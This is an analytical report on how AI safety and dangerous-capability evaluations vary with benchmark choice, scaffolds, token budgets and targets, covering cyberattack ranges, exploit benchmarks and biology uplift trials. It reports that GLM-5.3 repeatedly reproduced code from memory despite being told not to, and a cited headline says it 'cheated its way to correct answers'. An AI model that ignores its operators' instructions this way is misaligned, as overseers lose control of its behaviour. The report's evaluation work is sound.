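If models change places from one benchmark to the next, an overall safety ranking depends on which benchmarks someone happened to choose. The generalisability coefficient, G, estimates how far a ranking would hold up with a different selection. For models tested on n benchmarks, a simple version is:

G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ᵣ / n)

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between the models' underlying overall levels, and σ²ᵣ is the variance in scores that a model's own average and the benchmark's difficulty don't explain. G is 1 if the averages reflect only lasting differences between models, and 0 if they reflect none.

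Two invented groups of models show the calculation, with ranks in brackets:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 (1st) | 80 (1st) | 85 (1st) | 85 |
| B | 80 (2nd) | 74 (2nd) | 71 (2nd) | 75 |
| C | 70 (3rd) | 56 (3rd) | 69 (3rd) | 65 |
| | | | | |
| D | 95 (1st) | 55 (3rd) | 84 (1st) | 78 |
| E | 80 (2nd) | 70 (2nd) | 75 (2nd) | 75 |
| F | 65 (3rd) | 85 (1st) | 66 (3rd) | 72 |

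The averages of A, B and C have a variance of 100. The leftover variance is 16, which contributes 16 / 3, or 5.3, to the variance of the averages. That leaves 94.7 for real differences between the models, so G is 94.7 / 100, or 0.95.

The averages of D, E and F have a variance of only 9, but the leftover variance of 252 should contribute 84 by itself. Subtracting 84 from 9 gives an estimate of −75 for σ²ₘ. A variance can't be negative, so statisticians set the estimate to zero, which makes G 0. Model D still ranks first, but adding a few more benchmarks like the second would put it last.

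Gringras used a fuller version that also counts changes of scaffold. In March the estimated variance between models was slightly negative, so G was 0.000, with a 95% interval of 0.000 to 0.752. On the project's website, Gringras concluded that model rankings "reverse completely across benchmarks" and that composite safety indices are unreliable. The claim about rankings was too strong even then, because G can be zero without a complete reversal. A G of zero means that the data show no stable differences between models beyond what the variation in each model's scores would produce.

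The October revision leaves out Gemini because one of its four benchmarks is missing, which raises G to 0.251, with an interval of 0.000 to 0.879. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark instead of Gemini gives 0.58. In March, Gringras had also projected that G would stay at zero with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, so collecting more data seemed pointless. The revised projection is 0.51. Swings of about this size should be expected with so few models. The interval comes from redrawing the set of models at random, with repeats allowed, and five models can form only 126 different sets.

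G also depends on which models are compared. Six leading models may have fairly similar overall safety, and adding much weaker ones would probably raise G without making the ranking of the leaders more reliable.

The study shows that someone who averages these four benchmarks has no good evidence that the resulting ranking is stable. It doesn't show that composite indices are useless, but it would be reasonable to ask the makers of combined risk indices to publish their own G. Capability benchmarks may well do better, since a single component explained 69% of the variation in the EU study's example.

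### Scaffolds and capability scores

Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023) estimated that some improvements made after training raised capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. METR (2024) then measured such gains on 195 tasks, mostly in programming, question answering and estimation. With the same basic scaffold, success rose from 5% for the raw version of GPT-4 to 30% for OpenAI's June 2023 release, a gain of 26 points before rounding. METR's changes to the scaffold included more tools and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Together, the changes added another 8 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Two publicly available scaffolds did worse than the basic one.

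METR tentatively concluded that it's hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. But METR tried a limited set of techniques and spent only a day or two adapting the raw model, which probably exaggerated OpenAI's share of the gain.

More recent results suggest that scaffolds have a larger effect. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave five models the same 139 GAIA questions in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, another had separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing, and the third wrote a complete plan before starting work. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds.

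The 28-point gap leaves out runs that crashed because of a software fault. These were about a fifth of Opus's harder runs in the two planning scaffolds, where it did better. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, but 28 is probably closer to the truth if the crashed questions weren't unusually hard. The scaffolds' structure may not explain the whole gap, because ReAct also used a web browser while the others used a search function.

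Opus gained more from the planning scaffolds on the harder questions than the smaller Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. GPT-5.5's scores, by contrast, varied by only 6 points. An evaluator who tested both models only in ReAct would have underestimated Opus much more than GPT-5.5.

Public leaderboards show differences of a similar size. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the same model's SWE-bench scores typically span 15.6 points across scaffolds, while the scores of different models in the same scaffold span 12.0. This isn't a controlled comparison, because teams choose which combinations to submit. Repeat submissions of the same scaffold and model also differed by a median of 5.4 points, perhaps because the teams had changed the scaffold between submissions. Scaffolds also affect scores for finding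 software flaws. *SWE-Test* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 16.7% in its developer's scaffold and 3.7% in a neutral one.

Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank, depending on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similar the rankings of the same models are across scaffolds, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research, but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, which tests whether an agent can use websites. The second figure is very uncertain, with an interval of 0.004 to 0.577. A scaffold may also help with some tasks and hurt with others, leaving the total score almost unchanged.

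In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), for example, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task in the newer version of *CORE-Bench* in at least one scaffold, so choosing the best scaffold for each task would have given both models 100%. An ordinary user can't know in advance which scaffold will work, but an attacker who can tolerate failures and tell when an attempt has succeeded could try them all.

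## Cyber scores under different tools, budgets and targets

In July 2026, government testers in the US and Britain found that a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. In November, an Israeli security company reported that two other Chinese models had matched or beaten five American ones. Chinese models improved over those months, but the two tests also used different tools, budgets, targets and American models for comparison.

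### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs two kinds of cyber test. Narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as reverse engineering or cryptography. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model with the closed models that perform about as well and counts the months between their releases.

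Every model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 performed similarly to the older models at all four difficulty levels, though only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level.

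The range called "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI thinks the attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The security company Irregular saw a similar pattern in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, where the model did best on short, bounded tasks and less well on multi-stage attacks and open-ended research. AISI treats its range results as the weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

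On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro was at least seven months behind the frontier and probably more, a longer lag than "four to seven months" suggests. It scored below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't one of the strongest cyber models of its time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says the gap between open and closed models has narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Both figures come from similar internal tests, so the comparison is reasonable. But in its first trends report, AISI had put the gap at four to eight months, using outside data on open and closed models in general. Comparing that figure with the new one would suggest that the gap had barely changed.

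### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment a week later. They could run only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

CAISI tested Kimi on ExploitBench, which it had also used for GLM-5.2. The benchmark's 41 tasks are based on known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and a model earns partial credit for each milestone on the way to a working attack. Kimi scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi never reached the most serious milestone, full control over what code the target runs, while the best US models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi's score consists entirely of partial credit, so it would be a poor basis for a threshold about finished attacks.

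Kimi averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps.

The testers also placed Kimi on CAISI's statistical scale, but they had to estimate its cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' estimates drew on more kinds of task. They gave Kimi a wider margin of error, but that would not correct the estimate if Kimi were better at moving through networks than at exploiting browser flaws. As in the GLM-5.2 assessment, the US models ran without their usual filters.

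### How the token budget affects success

AISI's range results show average progress as a model uses its budget of 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It then kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. If AISI had set a much smaller budget, it might have found the two models equal, or GLM-5.2 slightly ahead. A small budget can therefore hide a difference between models as well as understate what each can do.

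A larger token budget helps only until the model stalls, after which the model uses the extra tokens to retry the same obstacle. AISI can't tell from the curves whether GLM-5.2 lacked the technical skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The distinction matters because a better scaffold could help with planning, and a human attacker could take over where the model got stuck.

AISI checked whether the token budget affected its estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models on the narrow tasks. It ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, 20 times the original limit, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones, though the scores themselves may have changed.

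Absolute scores can rise a lot when models are rerun with more tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a web summary of another study, researchers reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed with a larger budget of 10 million tokens, and the model's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Part of this rise may come from the second chance rather than the larger budget. If a model has an independent 50% chance on every attempt, rerunning only its failures raises its success rate to 75% even with the same budget. Rerunning the successes too would separate the two effects.

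Repeated attempts also raise the chance of at least one success on cyber ranges. If Kimi's true chance of completing The Last Ones is one in ten, someone who ran the model ten times would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success. The true chance is very uncertain, though, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true chance anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Whether such a model "can" complete the attack depends on how much failure the evaluator tolerates. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests choosing a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and defining the model's capability level as the difficulty at which its results fall to that rate. Kimi's one success in ten attempts on The Last Ones would just meet a 10% standard but fall far short of the 50% that METR uses for its time horizon. The UK AISI found that GPT-5.5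 succeeded in three of ten attempts, which meets only the 10% standard, while a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, which meets both. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", that no model had solved before. Its public name hadn't changed, so evaluators should report the exact model version with each score.

Price affects how many attempts an attacker can afford. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could run Opus once or DeepSeek about 71 times. The extra runs would help much more if DeepSeek failed for different reasons each time than if it always got stuck at the same step.

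### Ranges without defenders

The ranges are easier targets than most real company networks. They have no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The builders also include a route to the goal and give the model its first foothold, while a real attacker has to get in first and can't be sure a route exists.

Without defenders, a model can keep trying until its tokens run out. On a monitored network, each noisy attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the model and shut it out, so a larger token budget might help much less. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of catching the model at each of 32 steps. Even a model that makes no mistakes would then finish unnoticed only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). That chance falls further if the model needs several attempts at each step.

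For this reason, the UK AISI says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. In a joint publication with CAISI, it concludes only that Kimi can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, if someone directs it to and provides the initial access. That is still worrying, since many organisations have weak defences. AISI plans to build ranges with active defenders, partly because undefended ones will soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

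### GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. CAISI had estimated the same gap for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 was far more capable than GLM-5.2, but US models had also improved.

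Several other groups ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, including Japan's AI Safety Institute, whose results were reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute gave each model one try at each of the 41 tasks, with a limit of 300 exchanges, and scored the results from 0 to 16. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2.

The institute looked at the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the tasks. Whatever it had written there earned nothing. The institute then changed three settings in the scaffold, which controlled whether the model reasoned before acting and whether it could see its earlier reasoning. It tested both models again:

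| Model | First settings | Corrected settings |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 |

The correction raised GLM-5.2's score by about half a point and GLM-5.3's by almost eight, which reversed their order. A similar fault put DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom of the EU study. The Japanese institute changed all three settings at once and doesn't know which one mattered most.

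Four weeks earlier, the institute had reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. After the correction, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level on eight tasks, GLM-5.2 on none and Claude Opus 4.8 on one. GLM-5.3 also beat Opus's average of 5.22. But the institute had published the same Opus figure in its earlier report, so it apparently didn't rerun Opus with the new settings. The comparison between the two GLM models is therefore sounder than the one with Opus.

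The corrected figure is close to Z.ai's own result of about 8.70. CAISI's result is higher, at about 9.8, but CAISI counted the best of three tries. Both numbers are valid, since an attacker who can retry may care more about the best of three, while a single-try score is closer to what a user should expect from one run.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Chance could easily explain a difference of six. The result also fits CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was four months behind, because Mythos Preview, which it roughly matched, was about four months older.

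Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its business depends on controlled access to models. A finding that a rival's free model nearly equals Mythos Preview supports Anthropic's case against releasing such models openly, though it also makes Anthropic's product look less impressive.

ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, while Chrome surrounds it with further protections, so even a complete exploit on the benchmark isn't a successful attack on someone's browser. Conversely, the Japanese institute warns that failure under one set of conditions doesn't show that an open-weight model lacks the ability, because attackers can change its tools and instructions as they like.

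### Tests by companies

Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3 with a different benchmark, CyberGym, reporting better results than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, describes a generous CyberGym set-up: the Claude Code scaffold, maximum reasoning effort and no time limit. That is reasonable for measuring the model's best performance, but developers also choose which results to emphasize.

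Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, which require a model to choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that Kimi K3 had completed one in August. In separate assessments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all twelve of its scenarios.

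Those tests weren't identical to GLM-5.3's, so the exact gap is unknown. If Astra's ten scenarios were all among the 13, GLM-5.3 could have completed at most three of them, which would still leave it far behind. If Astra had different scenarios, some of the gap might come from differences in difficulty. A model that gets more attempts is also more likely to complete a scenario "at least once".

The AI testing company Vals found a smaller gap on two simulated company networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average and OpenAI's Daybreak completed 81%, according to the Russian site the-geek.ru. Daybreak is OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, and only trusted partners can use it. An attack cost $2 to $3 in tokens with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol. Vals's scoring gives credit for partial progress, whereas Irregular counted only completed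 scenarios, so a model that often gets most of the way will look much better under Vals's scoring.

The Israeli company A Security published its results on 23 November. It ran its four-agent system with each model, following up the same 100 leads on possible flaws in specially built web applications. Each application had 14 planted flaws and some realistic defences, such as firewalls and limits on repeated requests. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, while GLM-5.3 averaged 86% and was the only model to find every flaw at least once across three runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash also averaged 86%, and the other four American models did worse.

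With 14 flaws, the difference between 93% and 86% is a single flaw. The choice of comparison models matters more. The five commercial models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and none came from Anthropic. Two of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, were no longer their makers' newest models. The test is therefore good evidence that cheap Chinese models work well in A Security's system, but little evidence that they had overtaken the best American models.

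Each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 with DeepSeek, $10.49 with GLM-5.3, and between $9.54 and $31.85 with the commercial models. These figures cover only the four agents, not the earlier work of finding leads.

A Security sells AI-based security, so a test in which a cheap model does well inside its system also advertises the system. Irregular also works in AI security, where alarming findings attract attention. Security companies had similar reasons to publicise GLM-5.2 in June, when tests by Graphistry and Semgrep put it level with leading US models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Those tests covered investigating incidents and finding flaws, so they don't contradict AISI's result on long attacks. These commercial interests don't make the results false, but they are a reason to check how each test was configured and which opponents the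 model faced before relying on the headline result.

### Which reversals are real

| Evaluator | Model | Scaffold | Budget | Target | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | – | 2.5M tokens, 5 attempts | 70 narrow tasks | Average success rate | Similar to Opus 4.6 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | – | 100M tokens, 10 runs | The Last Ones, undefended | Average progress | Similar to Opus 4.5 |
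| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Kimi K3 | – | 100M tokens, 10 runs | The Last Ones, undefended | Average steps out of 32 | 17 (best US models 28.5) |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | – | Best of 3 tries | ExploitBench | Points out of 16 | About 9.8 |
| Anthropic, September | GLM-5.3 | – | 410 attempts | ExploitBench | Complete exploits | 50 (Mythos Preview 56) |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | GLM-5.3 | First settings | 1 try, 300 exchanges | ExploitBench | Points out of 16 | 0.61 (GLM-5.2 2.80) |
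| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | GLM-5.3 | Corrected settings | 1 try, 300 exchanges | ExploitBench | Points out of 16 | 8.34 (GLM-5.2 3.37) |
| Irregular, October | GLM-5.3 | – | – | 13 multi-stage scenarios | Completed at least once | 3 |
| Vals | DeepSeek | – | – | Two simulated company networks | Average share of tasks | 73% (Daybreak 81%) |
| A Security, November | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Four-agent system | 3 runs, 100 leads | Web applications with planted flaws | Share found per run | 93% (Gemini 3.8 Flash 86%) |

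A reversal in ranking is real only if the models and tasks stay the same and only the conditions change. The Japanese test is the only clear case in the table, with two Chinese models swapping places. GLM-5.3 also moved from below Claude Opus 4.8's score of 5.22 to above it, but that change is less certain because Opus apparently had no second run.

The change between July and November mostly comes from comparing different models, on different tests, against different groups. Kimi K3 was behind the best US models on a long network attack, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was ahead of a weaker group on web applications. Neither model took the other's test, so both results can be right.

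The results also show real progress. Kimi got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on the same range with the same budget, and GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's corrected score on ExploitBench. In July, AISI had warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. At least on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview about four months after Mythos Preview appeared.

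### Code from memory

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had deliberately added to open-source code. Irregular reviewed successful runs and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of them. The remembered code sometimes provided an early clue and sometimes supported a conclusion the model had already reached.

A model that remembers the original program can notice what the testers changed without working out whether the code is safe, so its score partly reflects memory. Memory wouldn't reveal an unknown flaw in the original program, because the remembered copy would contain the same flaw. It also wouldn't help with a company's private code, which the model has never seen. It could help with a mistake recently introduced into a well-known project, which is closer to what the test measured.

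Suppose a model finds 50 of 100 planted flaws, and memory contributed to 40 of those 50 successes (80%). If the model would have missed all 40 without the remembered code, its score on unfamiliar code would be 10%. If memory only confirmed what it had already worked out, its score would still be 50%. We can't tell from the 80% figure where in this range the true score lies, but we could find out by testing the model on new code of similar difficulty.

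Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so it isn't a reason to discount only Chinese results. If models remember different amounts of a program, even their ranking may partly reflect their training data. Cutting off internet access doesn't help, because the knowledge is already in the model. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did. Help Net Security reports that Irregular advises operators of such models to monitor the reasoning as well as the actions and results, and to check that the model follows instructions.

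ExploitBench has a related weakness. The software flaws it uses are public, so, as the Japanese institute points out, a model may have seen analyses, fixes or even working exploits in training. A Security avoided this by building its applications for the test. GLM-5.3 did well on that test too, so memory of particular programs can't explain all of its ability. Kumari also reports that Anthropic's researchers found previously unknown flaws with the model's help, but this doesn't measure what the model can do alone.

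### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

The American contractor Booz Allen Hamilton tested 18 American and Chinese models for its Cyber Weapon Index, which Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduces. The index averages two scores:

Index = (Vulnerability Research Score + Kill Chain Attainment Score) / 2

For the first score, a model looks for flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. In an easy version, the flaws are planted in a small part of the program, while in a hard version the model has to find new flaws in a much larger part. The second score measures how far the model gets through seven stages of an intrusion into a live test network, once with login details and once without. Booz Allen awards points based on the network's logs, so a model gets no credit for just claiming success. Anthropic's Claude Mythos came first in the original ranking, with scores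 of 74 and 86, for an index of 80.

The report says 17 of the 18 models got into the network, but only one could carry out the full attack. An average of the scores for the two halves of the job doesn't show which half a model is good at. A model that scores 80 and 20 has the same average as one that scores 50 on both, but the first might be very useful to an attacker who already knows how to move through a network.

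Booz Allen argues that risk increasingly comes from the whole system, meaning the model with its harness, tools and freedom to act, and that testing models by themselves understates the danger. The controlled scaffold studies support this, as does the Japanese test, in which three scaffold settings turned GLM-5.3 from a very weak performer into a strong one. Defenders need to know what the complete system can do because that is what an attacker will use.

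But the index still gives one score to each model. Rating whole systems would require a separate score for every combination of model and harness, so 18 models in five harnesses would need 90 sets of tests. Even then, the best combination might be one that nobody had tried. A developer deciding whether to release an open-weight model also doesn't know which harness attackers will use with it. A practical compromise would be to test each model in several good harnesses and publish the best result with the configuration that produced it.

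Booz Allen has a commercial interest in its report's findings because it launched Guile, a product that misleads AI attackers with decoys, alongside the report, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. The company says its countermeasures cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in its own tests. If outsiders confirmed this, scores from undefended targets would be a poor guide to how well an attack would work on a network with this kind of defence.

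The first rankings soon went out of date. Booz Allen reissued the report with an addendum that tests newly released models and replaces the original rankings where noted, but left the first results unchanged as a baseline. A model can drop from third place to sixth because three better ones have come out, even if its original score was right and it is no less dangerous. A model's score and the stage it reached are therefore more useful to a defender than its rank, provided Booz Allen kept the network and the scoring the same in both rounds.

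## From biology benchmarks to people in a laboratory

A language model can break into a practice network by itself, but in biology a person still does most of the laboratory work. A model's score on a biology test measures the information the model can supply. How much that information helps depends on whether the user asks useful questions, notices wrong answers and has the manual skill to carry out correct instructions.

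In 2025 leading models passed human experts on several biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which people with almost no laboratory experience used models of that generation. The models didn't significantly increase the number of people who completed a set of laboratory tasks.

### What the tests ask for

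Knowledge questions ask for facts, usually in multiple-choice format. Troubleshooting questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask for the cause or the remedy. Protocol-writing tasks require a plan for a whole experiment, which is graded by an expert or against a detailed marking scheme.

The best-known troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Each question comes with several statements, and the test-taker must pick out every correct one. Expert virologists scored 22%, which understates their knowledge because the marking is strict. Someone with an independent 74% chance of judging each of five statements correctly would get full marks on 22% of questions (0.74⁵).

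In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. "Better than experts" therefore means better than one expert working alone and fairly quickly. In a real laboratory, a virologist with a failed experiment would probably ask a colleague for help.

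In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the laboratory trial's senior authors. Until then, companies could point to below-expert scores as evidence that a model posed little biological risk. The same year, Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported that the company couldn't rule out a dangerous level of uplift from Opus 4, which it released with stricter safeguards.

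In 2026, a pre-release model tested by SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, set a new record on the VCT. On two related tests, it beat all but two of the other models after a correction for refusals. Those two, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. If the corrected score counts only answered questions, a model that refuses 90 out of 100 is scored on the other ten, which may well be easier than the ones it refused.

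Models didn't outscore experts on every test. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, while experts scored 54%. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) still included an open-ended version of this test in June. The UK AI Security Institute found that models with search and coding tools could increasingly produce feasible protocols and help design plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. But models still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish.

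### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI models could help novices with biology tasks. They gave 57 people tasks from eight sets of biology tests, with either several AI models or only the internet. After adjustment for differences between people and questions, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI.

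On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, above the experts' 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, AI raised novices' scores from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. In molecular biology, experts still outscored novices with AI, 32.5% to 25.3%.

The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, almost twice the score of novices with AI help. Most novices tried to check the models' answers, but checking doesn't help much if they can't tell which answers are wrong. A model's own score may therefore overstate what an untrained user gets from it.

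The opposite happened on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the novices' higher score to the back-and-forth between person and model. But a few participants came across the test's questions online, so the result is weak evidence for that explanation.

AI made no clear difference on a long virology task (53.4% with it, 58.2% without). All participants received the key scientific paper, so the models' ability to find relevant literature was no longer an advantage. The uplift from a model depends on what the person already has, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

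Only ten people, none with a science background, did all the written tests. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a review from the University of Virginia, calls both this study and the laboratory trial randomised controlled trials and considers them the most rigorous attempts so far to measure the risk empirically. The term "randomised controlled trial" fits the laboratory trial better. Zhang and colleagues assigned the coding tasks at random, but the ten people in the written tests alternated between having AI and not having it.

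The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty with the models' safeguards. That figure is the share who gave no indication of difficulty, so it may include some who met a refusal but did not mention it.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

The research organisation Active Site ran the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory with no teacher.

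The control group of 76 could use search engines, YouTube, scientific papers and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked AI tools, email and messaging. The other 77 participants had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups. Neither group could study for the tasks outside the sessions.

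The five tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants learned to measure small volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured an amount of RNA. They had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each one came from.

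The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling the DNA) and virus production. The risk ratio in this table is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The rates for the other individual tasks are calculated from the ratios and differences reported in the paper.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
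|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants.

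Cell culture came closest to statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the AI group's lead was larger, at 79.7% to 62.5%, and significant (p = 0.025). However, the researchers tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests. With the simplest correction, p would have to be below 0.0125 to count as significant. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier, typically after three attempts instead of four.

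Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives a count of 16 out of 17. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A few successful people can therefore put their group ahead at every step.

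### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The trial leaves open whether AI had an effect. So few people completed the core tasks that two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The interval for the risk ratio is consistent with AI lowering the completion rate from 6.6% to under 2% or raising it to about 17%. An equivalence test like the one in Gringras's scaffold experiment would need a much narrower interval to show that the two groups were practically the same.

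The researchers expected completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A 90% chance would require around 440 people in each group, by the usual approximate formula.

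Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial fairly clearly rules out the 15-point increase they expected, since its interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. But they also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and that is still within the interval for the ratio. Their clearest mistake was overestimating what novices could do in eight weeks.

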